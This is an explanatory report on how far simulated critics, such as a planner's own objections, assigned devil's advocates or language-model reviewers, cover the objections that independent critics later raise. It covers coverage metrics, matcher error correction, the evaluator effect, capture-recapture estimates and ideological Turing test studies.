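# How well simulated critics cover the objections real critics raise

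## Simulated critics, real critics and how an objection gets missed

Authors, planners and companies often criticise their own work before anyone outside sees it. They imagine an opponent, assign a colleague to object, or ask a language model (a program that writes text in reply to instructions) to attack the draft. They hope to find the serious objections early, while changes are still easy to make. Testing whether this works means comparing the objections the exercise produced with those that independent critics later raised.

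In a hypothetical case, a transport planner drafts a proposal for a city to replace its night buses with shared minibuses that passengers book through a phone app. Before sending it out, the planner lists ten possible objections, such as that the app might crash or the subsidy per trip might rise. Three reviewers then reply: an economist, an official of the drivers' union, and the manager of a hospital's night staff. Together they raise twelve distinct objections. Five of these are on the planner's list, so the planner's coverage, meaning the share of the reviewers' objections that the planner listed, is five in twelve. The planner missed the other seven, and no reviewer mentions the remaining five on the planner's list.

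An objection here means one specific criticism of one specific part of a claim, a plan, a paper or a model's output. "The costing leaves out overtime after midnight" is an objection, but "the costing is weak" is too vague to count. One paragraph from a reviewer may contain three objections. An objection need not be right or widely shared. The union official may have the overtime rules wrong, and the planner may be the only person who has noticed how often the app crashes.

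A simulated critic is a source of objections run by the author or on the author's behalf. A real critic is a person or body, independent of the author, that forms and states its own objections. The two differ in control more than in intelligence, because whoever runs a simulated critic decides when its list of objections is finished, but nobody can decide that for a real critic. John Stuart Mill drew nearly the same distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that to know the case against an opinion, one must hear the opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest". Hearing them from one's own teachers, along with the refutations, does not do them justice, in his view.

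### Critics by distance from the author

Several arrangements lie between the planner's private doubts and a stranger's letter. They differ in how much the critic shares with the author: the same information, the same habits of thought, the same stake in the result. From nearest to farthest:

1. The author's own second thoughts. The planner rereads the draft on Monday and winces at page four.
2. The author playing an opponent. The head is the same, but now it has instructions to argue the other side. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a manual for military and civilian staff, allows that people can do this to their own plans but warns that it involves "some tricky mental gymnastics".
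3. A colleague assigned to object, or devil's advocate. The handbook prefers this, especially where the colleague had little part in making the plan. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V introduced into the Catholic Church in 1587, whose holder had to argue against candidates for sainthood. Arguing was the duty; believing the argument was not.
4. A language model. It is hard to place. No career of its own rides on the proposal, and its training text covered more transport economics and labour law than the planner will ever read. But it works from the planner's documents and the planner's instructions, and the planner picks which of its objections to keep.
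5. A colleague who disagrees. This is the first real critic on the list, and a borderline one. The objections are sincere, but the colleague has the same employer and the same files as the author.
6. An outsider with access to confidential material, such as unpublished passenger counts.
7. An outsider without that access, who has only the published proposal.

Critics further from a plan have less stake in it but usually also know less about it, so this order does not rank them from worst to best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for companies that build the most capable AI systems. A company's statements about its own product may benefit from an insider's view, but they lack the credibility of a source without a conflict of interest. Third parties may not have that conflict but may still see too little to judge the risk.

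Access also comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where an evaluator can only send queries to a model and read its responses, from white-box access, where the evaluator can examine everything inside it, including the training data. Gray-box access lies in between and might include the model's intermediate reasoning. For questions about the company as well as the model, access can also mean board minutes and interviews with staff.

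Outsiders with good access may not be fully independent, because someone had to grant them that access. Evaluations of advanced AI are expensive and often depend on privileged access to the system, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, and risk-management standards offer little practical guidance on how to keep an assessor independent of the developer who grants it. The sixth critic can therefore become more like the third. A consultant whose report the company may edit or shelve is closer to an assigned colleague than their outside status suggests.

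### Language models, red-teaming and safety cases

A language model produces text in small pieces, each time computing which continuations of the text so far are likely and picking one. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. They then train it to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers or tasks whose answers a computer can check. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. The criticism a model produces depends heavily on the request. A user who asks for the three biggest weaknesses of a proposal will generally get three, however many there are, and a second run may produce a different three. A model can also write in the style of a union official, though it has never taken part in a pay negotiation. Objections count as simulated if the planner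 gets them by pasting the proposal into a model, but as the economist's own if the economist runs the model, checks the result and signs it.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures in a system or an argument by people or programs acting as adversaries. The "red" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice from that game through American Cold War simulations, where red was the Soviet Union, to the US National Security Agency's tests of classified computer systems in the 1980s, and then to AI. In AI, the term has mostly narrowed to mean testing. The US standards agency NIST defines "artificial intelligence red-teaming" in its glossary as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". CSET's *How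 to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes a kind of exercise in which testers are told what the model must not do, then try one prompt after another to make it do that. Majumdar and colleagues regret the narrowing. They argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking that questioned a plan's assumptions before anything was built, and that looking for flaws in a finished model leaves most of that out. Both senses matter for AI safety, because a developer can red-team the model or the argument that the model is safe.

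A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context", as Buhl, Sett and colleagues put it in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also ties the argument to a particular setting for training or use. A case for a chatbot therefore does not carry over to the same model once it controls a company's servers. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), nuclear, defence and automotive engineers have worked with such documents for six decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes an engineering definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims safety. The argument runs from a top claim ("this system will not cause serious harm in this use") down through smaller claims to test results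 and other evidence. Some of the smaller claims are that the model could not do the harmful thing even if it tried (inability), and others are that safeguards would stop it (control).

A defeater is a doubt that would undermine one of a case's claims if it stood, and conscientious teams look for defeaters themselves. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how one team compiled its list by reviewing the defeaters from an earlier case it was building on, brainstorming as a group, and noting further doubts while drafting. One entry is that an AI may use strategies no human would, so comparing it with human performance could understate the risk. Another is that two of the claims rest on the same proxy evaluation, so they lack independent support. These serious objections are simulated, because the team raised them against its own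 case.

### Four places to lose an objection

The planner missed seven of the reviewers' twelve objections. The classification below is this report's own and lists four points at which a simulation can lose an objection that a real critic would raise.

The simulator may miss an objection because it lacks a fact or expertise. For example, a planner who has never seen the drivers' contract doesn't know that it forbids split shifts. Thinking harder does not help, so someone has to provide the contract or bring in a person who knows it. A language model has the same problem if the contract is neither in its training text nor in its prompt.

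A simulator can also have the relevant knowledge and still not produce the objection. *The planner knows that many night cleaners are paid in cash and that the app accepts only bank cards, but never connects the two facts.* The philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford describes a larger version of this, called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Stanford argues that the history of science offers abundant evidence of scientists repeatedly failing even to think of serious rivals to the theories they held. A rival theory is much bigger than an objection about bus fares, and some of those scientists may have lacked facts as well as ideas, but the predicament is similar because a list of ten objections doesn't look incomplete to the person who wrote it.

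Testing inside AI companies can go wrong at either of these points. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on red-teaming by members of the public, takes up the complaint that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name, and that the teams are not diverse enough. A tester who works down the developer's list will find failures of the kinds on the list. (The paper uses "coverage" for a full view of a system's "harm surface", all the ways it could do harm. That is a different quantity from the share of real critics' objections.)

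An objection can also come up and then be lost when the author shortens the list. *The planner's rough notes include "phones are flat by 3 a.m.", but the planner cuts it because it looks trivial when reducing twenty-five worries to ten.* Outside critics aren't bound by that limit. The planner can recover the objection if they kept the notes. Asking a language model for only its top five objections loses objections in the same way, but there may be no notes to go back to.

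Finally, the author may see the objection but state it weakly or dismiss it. *The planner writes "some passengers may prefer a timetable", while the hospital manager writes that a nurse who cannot predict her arrival cannot accept a shift that starts at five.* Mill demanded that people know the opposing arguments "in their most plausible and persuasive form", and the planner's version falls well short of that. Whether the planner's version earns any credit depends on the matching rule, the test for deciding when two differently worded objections are the same.

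The first three losses look the same on the final list because the objection is absent in each case. Telling them apart requires the rough notes or a conversation with the planner, who by then has read the reviews and may sincerely feel that they knew about the cash wages all along. The distinction matters because a remedy for one loss can leave the others unfixed. A brainstorming technique may help the planner connect the cash wages with the bank cards, but it will not reveal a contract clause that nobody in the room has read. Keeping all twenty-five worries preserves the objection about flat phones but does not recover the one involving the nurse.

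### Useful and sufficient

People who argue about self-criticism often mix two questions, whether it improves the work and whether it can replace outside critics. The planner's afternoon may have been worthwhile even though the planner missed seven objections. Five of the objections the planner found mattered to the reviewers, and being able to deal with them before anyone wrote in was useful, but it wouldn't justify cancelling the reviews.

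Mill thought it "indispensable to imagine" opponents for any important truth that has no living ones, and to give them the strongest arguments a skilled devil's advocate could find. But he thought it absurd to do without real opponents where they exist, since they freely do for us what we would otherwise have to do ourselves "with much greater labour".

The best practical argument for relying on simulation is that formal red teams take time and staff that fast-moving organisations often lack. For this reason, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2021 handbook focuses on a "red team mindset", a set of quick techniques that people apply to their own problems, whereas the Ministry's earlier guidance centred on independent red teams. The handbook still rates an external team as very effective, because such a team has no investment in the plan, sees it fresh and may have expertise that the planners lack.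 It also acknowledges that the planners may resent the team or doubt that its members know enough to comment.

Replacing real critics is a harder standard for simulated critics to meet than being useful, and covering the same objections is only part of it. Even if a planner anticipated all twelve objections, the city council would have to take the planner's word that the search was honest and the answers were good. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI companies need outside auditors partly for this reason, since a company racing to release a product has an incentive to judge its own precautions sufficient, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise presents external review as an expected counter to confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. Brundage and colleagues still want the internal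 work to continue, and they describe auditing as a complement to it.

Usefulness is a modest standard, but self-criticism can still fail to meet it. The handbook warns that a team that treats its devil's advocate as a formality can become more confident in a flawed plan, because the plan has apparently passed a test. To find out whether self-criticism is useful, one can compare work that went through it with similar work that did not, without involving outside critics. To find out whether it can replace outside critics, someone has to collect their objections as well and closely examine the ones the author missed, since a single fatal objection among the seven would matter more than the five the planner caught.

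## How coverage is measured

The planner's coverage of five in twelve depends on how someone divided the reviewers' letters into objections, when the planner's list closed, and above all what counted as the same objection. Researchers who test language models as reviewers of scientific papers have worked out the procedure in most detail, because some journals and conferences publish their reviews.

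### From two lists to a number

Measuring coverage starts with splitting each review into single objections. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They split the human reviews by hand, following the reviewers' own bullet points, paragraph breaks and words like "First" and "Second". The reviews averaged about nine objections each, though one had 72. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, used a language model to split the reviews. Their written rules told it to make exactly one point per item, make each item understandable on its own, and merge points repeated within a review.

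The rules for counting objections affect the coverage figure. If the union official wrote that the costing omits overtime and night allowances, that could count as one objection or two. Counting it as two raises the reviewers' total to thirteen and changes the planner's coverage to 6/13 if the planner had thought of both, or 5/13 if not.

The simulated list of objections has to be final before anyone opens the real reviews, so that the reviews can't influence it. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, tested a system that criticises papers before submission. They kept the reviews, scores, authors' replies and later drafts from the models until the lists were final. The simulated and real critics also need to read the same version of the work, because authors revise after review and may fix the flaws that reviewers raised. Parsa and Rezaei could recover a pre-review version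 for only 3,398 of 10,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Then a person or a program compares every real objection with every simulated one and scores each pair for how likely the two are to be the same. Call the set of real objections H and their number |H|. Coverage is

R = (1/|H|) × (the number of objections in H whose best match in the simulated list reaches a threshold)

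Parsa and Rezaei set the threshold at a probability of 0.70. Only the best match counts, so a critic gains nothing by repeating a point.

This formula treats a misprint and a fatal flaw alike. A weighted version gives each real objection h a weight w for its seriousness:

weighted R = (sum of w over the matched objections) / (sum of w over all objections in H)

Suppose four of the reviewers' twelve objections would force a redesign of the night service, and the other eight need only quick fixes. The serious objections get a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, for a total of 20. If the planner's five matches include one serious objection, weighted coverage is 7/20, or 35%. If they include all four, it is 13/20, or 65%. Unweighted coverage is 42% in both cases.

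A critic can raise coverage simply by writing more. Precision, the share of a critic's objections that are correct and worth acting on, exposes this tactic, but it requires a judge of merit as well as a matcher. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists from the papers' own fields and counted an objection towards precision only if it was correct, significant and adequately supported. When two scientists rated the same objection, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on a three-level scale of significance only 60% of the time. (Parsa and Rezaei also report a "precision", but theirs depends only on matches with the human reviews, so a sound objection that no reviewer raised lowers it.)

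Fichtl and colleagues dealt with review length more directly. Their GPT-5 reviews contained a median of 36 objections, compared with 11 in the human reviews. They therefore also calculated the average coverage across all possible subsets of a long review that were as long as a typical human review. If only one of 36 objections matches a real one, a random draw of 11 includes it 31% of the time.

### When two objections are the same

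Kim and colleagues divide an objection into its target (the part of the work it is about), its criticism (what is wrong with that part) and its evidence. Two objections can then be related in four ways. Suppose the planner wrote, "The costing leaves out overtime, although the draft rota runs past midnight."

| What a reviewer might write | Relation to the planner's objection | Match? |
|---|---|---|
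| "The app accepts only bank cards." | Different target | No |
| "The costing uses fuel prices from three years ago." | Same target, different criticism | No |
| "The costing leaves out overtime, which was a large item in last year's payroll." | Same target and criticism, different evidence | Yes |
| "Shifts on the draft rota end after midnight, yet the costing has no overtime." | Same on all three | Yes |

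Measured coverage depends heavily on how similar two objections must be to count as a match. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of human reviewers of the same paper and found that 44% of one reviewer's objections had a counterpart in the other's review when a match required only the same target, but 26% did when it also required the same criticism. The scheme also doesn't account for an objection's strength, so the planner's weak remark about timetables gets either full credit for matching the hospital manager's objection or none.

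Broad remarks cause a different problem because one remark can match several specific points. Fichtl and colleagues found that a single general compliment from the model Llama 4 Scout matched six separate points in the human reviews, so they left praise out of the measurement. They report that the effect is much weaker for criticisms, which usually name a particular gap. Still, if "the costing is weak" were allowed to count, a matcher could credit the planner with every objection the economist made to the costing.

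Automatic matchers can disagree widely. Parsa and Rezaei gave two language models the same 45,568 pairs and the same threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 660 pairs as matches, while DeepSeek V4 Flash marked eight. The pairs came from ten papers with a total of 178 human objections, so DeepSeek's eight matches could cover at most 4.5% of the objections, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Parsa and Rezaei attribute the gap to calibration, because both models returned valid probabilities but on such different scales that 0.70 from one was not equivalent to 0.70 from the other.

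Two matchers can give nearly the same coverage while pairing different objections. Fichtl and colleagues ran three matchers over one set of objections. Average coverage was 0.37 with a language model that could consult the paper, 0.36 with a program that compares sentences by meaning, and 0.13 with one that counts shared words. The first two chose rather different pairs, with an agreement of only 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical choices, so they would give different answers about which objections the planner missed.

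### Correcting for a matcher's mistakes

If a matcher's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the matcher accepts, and specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejects. Accepted pairs are a mixture of true matches and false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

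true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their matcher and checked it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It accepted 61 of the 70 true matches, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and rejected 91 of the 94 non-matches, a specificity of 96.8%. It accepted 6.0% of pairs of objections by different human reviewers. Correcting for the matcher's errors gives a rate of (0.060 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 3.3% (Kim and colleagues report 3.4%, from unrounded figures). Roughly half of the apparent matches were false, because non-matches are so common that wrongly accepting 3% of them produces about as many acceptances as the true matches do.

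When matches are rare, a few mistakes by the matcher can change the corrected rate a lot. The specificity estimate is based on three mistakes in 94 pairs. Six mistakes would have lowered it to 93.6% and the corrected rate to zero. Kim and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate at 0 to 7.7%. They also note that every pair in their check included at least one AI objection, so they had to assume that the matcher makes mistakes at the same rate when it compares two human objections.

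False matches distort coverage more than they distort a rate over pairs, because every real objection is compared with the whole simulated list. If a matcher wrongly accepts 3.2% of non-matching pairs, and its mistakes are independent, an objection that is absent from a list of ten still has a 28% chance of being matched to something on it. For a list of 36, the chance is 69%. Real mistakes probably cluster, which would lower these chances, but a long list will still tend to inflate coverage even after someone has checked the matcher.

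### Real reviews are an incomplete standard

So far, coverage has been measured against the reviewers' twelve objections, but reviewers miss things too. If no reviewer shares the planner's worry about app crashes, it doesn't add to coverage, even though it may be the most useful objection on the list. In one example from Parsa and Rezaei, an AI objected that a paper had used different methods to extract answers from reasoning models and from other models, which could distort the comparison between them. No human review contained this objection. Parsa and Rezaei consider it specific and grounded in the paper, though they had not finished having experts judge such cases. Kim and colleagues did have experts judge the AI objections that no human had raised in their study, and the experts found 82% of them correct.

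An unmatched objection can be wrong, trivial or a real discovery, and the coverage score is the same in each case. A match doesn't prove that an objection is sound either, because the planner and the union official may both have the same mistaken idea of the overtime rules.

Human critics also share few objections with one another. The corrected rate of about 3% understates this overlap because it is a share of all possible pairs of objections. Two reviews with nine objections each form 81 pairs, and if two objections in each review match, that is 2.5% of the pairs but 22% of the objections. A more natural measure is the share of one human reviewer's objections that another also raises, which Kim and colleagues found to be 26%. A simulated critic that covered a quarter of a reviewer's objections would therefore do about as well as a second human reviewer, though far short of 100%. Fichtl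 and colleagues make this comparison by holding out one human review at a time and scoring it against the others as if a machine had written it.

### The evaluator effect

Usability specialists, who look for problems in a product's interface by watching people use it or by inspecting it themselves, also found decades ago that evaluators differ in the problems they report. Many had long treated one evaluator's list as a finding about the product. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators watched the same four videotaped sessions and reported 93 problems between them. Of these, 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% on only one.

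Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviewed eleven studies and found the effect among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. Average any-two agreement, which is the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number either found, ranged from 5% to 65%. This measure runs lower than coverage. For example, the planner and the reviewers share five of seventeen distinct objections, an agreement of 29%, although the planner's coverage is 42%. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 such agreement figures and found a median of 27%, which corresponds to a coverage of about 43% for two lists of equal length. The median was 59% in studies where evaluators had watched the same users, so the disagreement came partly from seeing different things and partly from judging the same things differently.

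Experienced evaluators disagree too. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 usability professionals in two groups analysed recorded sessions. On average, each reported about a third of the problems their group found. For problems that at least one member had called serious or critical, the share was 50% in one group and 40% in the other. Of the problems that several people reported, between 24% and 30% were rated critical by one professional and minor by another. This disagreement complicates weighted coverage, because somebody has to set the weights.

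Some of the effect may come from how problems are matched. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), Hornbæk and Frøkjær asked 52 novice evaluators to group one set of problem descriptions using four techniques, and the techniques produced different groupings. In a separate experiment, they compared matches made by individuals, by teams and by ten independent experts. All three sets of matches showed an evaluator effect of similar size but disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest giving up the assumption that a correct matching exists. If they are right, an automatic matcher's sensitivity and specificity measure how well it imitates the particular people who labelled the test pairs, and estimates corrected with those figures still depend on how those people match problems.

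### Estimating what nobody has raised

Low overlap has a useful side, because critics who find different things find more together. If each critic finds a share λ of all the objections there are, and the critics work independently, one critic misses a given objection with probability 1 − λ and all n miss it with probability (1 − λ)^n. Together they find a share of

1 − (1 − λ)^n

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this curve to data from eleven usability studies. The average λ was 0.31, so three evaluators would find 67% of the problems and five would find 84%. But λ varied a lot. For a telephone banking system, it was 0.21 among people without usability training, 0.38 among usability specialists, and 0.58 among specialists who also knew that type of interface.

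The formula overestimates coverage because it treats every objection as equally easy to find. Suppose that half the objections to a plan are obvious, with a 60% chance of occurring to any one critic, and half are obscure, with a 2% chance. The average chance is still 31%, but five critics will find only 54% of the objections, because they keep finding the same obvious ones. Nielsen and Landauer's data may show the same pattern. Fifteen people tested an office software package and ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person.

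The overlap between two critics' lists can also be used to estimate how many objections neither has found. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and later checking what share of a second catch is marked. Researchers brought the method, called capture–recapture, into software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Its purpose there is to decide whether an inspection can stop, as Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*.

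Suppose two people read the minibus proposal separately. One lists 12 objections, the other lists 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second reader has found 4 of the first reader's 12, or a third. If the readers are independent, the second has probably found about a third of everything, so the total is around 30:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different objections, so neither reader has raised about 12 of the estimated 30. Nielsen and Landauer's formulas give the same estimate. One reader finds 11 objections on average and two together find 18, so λ is 2 − 18/11, or 0.36, and the total is 11/0.36, or about 30.

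If the two lists shared 9 objections instead of 4, the estimated total would be 120/9, or about 13. The lists would also contain 13 different objections between them, so none would seem to be missing, and the planner could reasonably stop looking.

Two lists are weak evidence for that decision. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that, in tests on real inspections, no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates were substantially too low. Estimates can be too low simply because some objections are harder to find than others. If there are 100 objections, half obvious and half obscure as before, two independent critics will each list about 31 and share about 18, so the estimated total is only 53. The estimate can also be too high. If an economist reads only the costing and a union official reads only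 the rota, their lists will share almost nothing, however few objections there are.

The estimate is least reliable for a self-critic when both lists come from near-copies of one source. Suppose the lists of 12 and 10 came from two runs of the same language model, or from the planner and a colleague who has worked at the next desk for ten years. They share nine objections because the two critics know and overlook the same things. The formula then gives a low estimate of how many objections remain, even though the overlap mostly reflects how alike the critics are. Using different AI models may not solve this, since Kim and colleagues found that objections from two different models matched about six times as often as objections from two human reviewers. The formula for n critics also fails for copies. If a critic finds 40% of the objections, five independent critics of that quality will find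 92%, but five perfect copies will still find 40%.

Comparing the two lists cannot show that the estimate of 13 is too low, because they can overlap just as much when both miss the same objections as when they include every objection. Finding the error takes a different kind of critic, such as the hospital manager. If the manager sends in ten objections and only two are among the thirteen already listed, the estimate rises to (13 × 10) / 2, or 65.

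## Imagined opponents and what opponents actually say

Suppose a planner spends an hour arguing with an imaginary union official before sending out a minibus proposal. The planner recalls what unions have said about other schemes, guesses what this official believes about minibuses, words an objection ("drivers will lose their night allowance"), and writes an answer to it. Each step can go wrong. The planner can recall only familiar arguments, may guess the official's beliefs wrongly, and may word the objection too mildly. The planner also judges the answer, and so may accept a poor one.

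Psychologists have mostly tested these steps one at a time, by counting ideas, asking people to pass as their opponents, and checking how accurately people predict others' opinions. None of the experiments below measured coverage.

### Writing both speakers' lines

In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, Zavala and Kuhn (2017) gave 60 American undergraduates a list of a city's problems, such as teen crime and high housing costs, and what each of two candidates for mayor promised to do. Half the students wrote an essay on the candidates' merits. The other half wrote an argument between two television commentators, one for each candidate, so they had to write each side's replies to the other.

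The dialogues contained more separate ideas than the essays (an average of 9.3, compared with 6.7) and many more comparisons between the candidates. Comparisons that drew on several issues averaged 1.67 per dialogue and 0.40 per essay. But the dialogues were not significantly more likely to include a straightforward criticism of one candidate's plans.

All 60 students then wrote a short television speech for the candidate they preferred. The dialogue group seemed more critical in these speeches, with odds of making a criticism about 40 times higher. That figure exaggerates the difference because it compares criticisms with unsupported claims, and the dialogue group made only a fifth as many unsupported claims. By the same calculation, the group's odds of mentioning a candidate's proposals were 26 times higher, although the average number of mentions rose only from 2.3 to 3.5. In a doctoral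 thesis covering the same kinds of task, Zavala concludes more cautiously that the benefit largely failed to carry over to the speech.

The students had all the relevant facts, so the experiment tested whether they would connect those facts, not whether they could supply missing ones. No real supporters of the two candidates took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether the commentators' arguments resembled theirs. Zavala and Kuhn regard imagined dialogue as a productive but less desirable substitute for real dialogue.

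### Passing as an opponent

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, which can check how closely an imagined opponent resembles a real one. A person writes as if they held the opposing view, and people who really hold it judge whether the writer passes as one of them. The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as human.

Econlib quotes an account of a 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, who recruited student "hawks" and "doves" during the Vietnam War. Each student wrote some statements that a typical hawk on campus would endorse and others that a typical dove would. A second group of hawks rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by hawks. Doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks.

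Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, found a similar weakness in the debate over ObamaCare, the American health-care law. Supporters and opponents of the law, offered a reward for accuracy, described the most common arguments on both sides, and software compared these imitations with genuine arguments. Participants could reproduce the other side's case only to a limited extent, and those who knew more about politics described their own side better but not their opponents'. The imitations were generally *less* extreme than the real arguments, although the paper's title suggests caricature. The planner's remark that "some passengers may prefer a timetable" is too mild in the same way.

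A British experiment gave more encouraging results. For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people on opposite sides of three issues, Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing which side the writers were on. A reason written for the other side passed if people who held that view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. The pass rate was 54% for vaccines, about 65% for Brexit and 71% for veganism.

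Those pass rates are hard to interpret because many genuine reasons also fall below the average for their own side. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the rates show success or failure. The average ratings are more informative. Imitations scored lower than genuine reasons on all six positions, but usually not by much. The gap was widest among vaccine supporters, who gave 5.96 to reasons from other supporters and 5.21 to imitations by opponents of vaccination. For reasons not to be vegan, the gap was only 0.03.

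Before raters saw the reasons, Brand and colleagues changed them into the first person and removed insults, so that "They are one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic" became "I think I will become magnetic". The ratings therefore measure whether people know their opponents' reasons more than whether they can state them fairly. People who said they often discussed the issue with opponents were no more likely to pass.

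Imitators did better still in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In that study, 902 American partisans wrote at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". About half were telling the truth and half were pretending, with a bonus for anyone who convinced most readers. The 746 readers earned money for spotting the fakes, but did no better than chance, even on statements supposedly from their own party. The writers' predictions of how many readers they would convince were unrelated to the results, so a planner who finds the imaginary official convincing probably shouldn't trust that feeling much.

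Experimental History suggests that its result may differ from Yeomans's because the issues differed, or because Yeomans asked for lists of arguments rather than a whole statement. The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions do. In both, readers struggled to tell genuine responses from fake ones, while statistical comparison found differences the readers had missed. One of Experimental History's statistical models correctly classified about 70% of the statements as genuine or fake. It may be easier to fool a reader than to match what opponents actually say.

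Passing such a test is also different from having good coverage. "Drivers will lose their night allowance" might convince every union official in the country that a colleague wrote it, yet the real official's letter may contain four other objections. The tests of Brand and colleagues and of Experimental History check whether an invented argument is believable, and do not count the genuine arguments that the imitator left out. Yeomans comes closer, since participants had to give the *most common* arguments, but even that favours standard points over the objection that only a hospital manager would make. And none of these tests let the judges ask questions, as Turing's did. (In another variant, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people defend their own or the opposing side, but the aim was to reduce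 hostility towards opponents, not to see how accurately people imitate them.)

### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 24 experiments that gave no consistent sign that imagining another person's perspective makes people more accurate on tasks such as guessing a partner's preferences. In a survey in the same paper, 68% of 336 people predicted that it would make others more accurate on such tasks.

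A 25th experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any method they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. The rest spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

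| Method | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate of number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Imagining led to a significantly larger average error than using no method, but the difference between those two groups in the number of exactly right predictions could be due to chance. Asking clearly helped, but people who had asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The predictors hardly noticed these differences, and estimated that they had got about 13 to 15 right whichever method they used.

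Imagining another person's views could do harm because it makes people rely less on their own. Eyal and colleagues found this across their experiments, and what people used instead was no more accurate. Couples tend to agree, so one partner's opinion is often a decent guess about the other's. A planner and a union official have less in common, so the planner's own views would be a worse starting point.

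Predicting whether someone will agree with a set of statements is also very different from predicting their objections. The predictors knew which topics would come up, while the planner has to guess the topics as well. That makes the planner's task harder, even without considering that the couples had been together for ten years on average. The statements were also deliberately unrelated, so an answer to one could not help with the next. In a real conversation about night shifts, the hospital manager might well mention something that changes the planner's view of the booking app.

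The planner can use this result before the formal review. A five-minute call to the hospital manager will probably improve the planner's imagined version of her more than an hour spent picturing her day. But the planner should not count any objection she raises on the call as one they anticipated.

### Answering the objection

Once the planner has written an objection, someone has to decide whether the answer to it is good enough, and people are lenient judges of their own arguments. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) showed this in an experiment with 237 people, who answered five short logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw every problem again, with a reminder of their own answer beside an answer and explanation attributed to another participant. On one problem, the reminder showed an answer they hadn't given, and the explanation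 attributed to the other participant was their own.

About half the participants later said they had noticed. Of the 108 others whose responses could be classified, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than their arguments for right answers (41%).

A second experiment, with 174 people, added a stage to see how critical people were while writing. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. Only 14% changed their answer, and participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. The same kind of swap followed, and 58% of the 86 people who missed it rejected their own argument, again more often when the answer was wrong.

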